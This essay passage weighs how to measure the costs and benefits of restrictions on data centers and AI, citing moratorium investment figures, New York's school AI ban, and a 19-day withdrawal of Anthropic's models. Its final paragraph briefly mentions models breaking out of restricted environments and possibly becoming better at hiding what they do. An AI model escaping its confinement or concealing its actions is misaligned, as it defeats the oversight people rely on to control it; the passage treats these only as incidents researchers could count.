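Other estimates are far higher. The website Live in the Future cites Bernstein research that puts the capacity "stranded" by opposition at 38 gigawatts and the frozen investment at $380 billion. Those figures seem to include any project held up by protest or a zoning dispute, whether or not it will open late. SemiAnalysis comes closer to estimating what would have happened without the halts, so its estimate is the better guide to their effect, though it is still a forecast.

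The amount of investment a moratorium freezes is a poor measure of its cost. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the figure for New York at $10 billion, but if a developer builds in Ohio instead, most of the benefits go there and the country as a whole loses little. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that slower construction will not stop demand for computing power. The benefit to residents is just as uncertain, since a halt may spare them higher bills but also denies them the tax revenue.

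These estimates are in gigawatts and dollars of investment, so they don't show whether anyone became poorer or died. The German nuclear study could estimate deaths because the reactors closed suddenly and researchers had detailed records of what replaced them. A comparable study of AI would need a similarly sudden restriction and records of what people used instead.

New York's ban on AI in schools might be suitable for such a study because it covers elementary and middle schools but not high schools. Researchers could compare changes in younger pupils' test scores with those of pupils the same age in cities without a ban, and use the high schools to check whether something else had changed in New York. Existing research gives little idea of what they would find. A Stanford review, reported by Education Week in November 2026, found that only 52 of 1,686 studies could test cause and effect.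 Pupils generally learned more when AI explained things or set exercises than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A ban could therefore help some classrooms and harm others.

The 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models offers another chance to measure the effects of a restriction. Businesses that relied on the models had to use something else, and few could have planned for it. Researchers could compare the output of these businesses with that of similar ones that used other companies' models. The loss of output would probably be small, since a slightly weaker model was available. Nineteen days is also far too short to reveal an effect on health. If a restriction delayed a new medicine, the deaths would come years later, and researchers would have to show that AI would have found the medicine sooner.

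The benefits would be even harder to estimate. The German researchers could put a price on the risk of a reactor accident because several had happened, but nobody has ever permanently lost control of an advanced AI. Researchers could count smaller incidents, such as models breaking out of restricted environments, before and after a company adopts stricter rules. Fewer incidents would be encouraging, unless the models had become better at hiding what they do.
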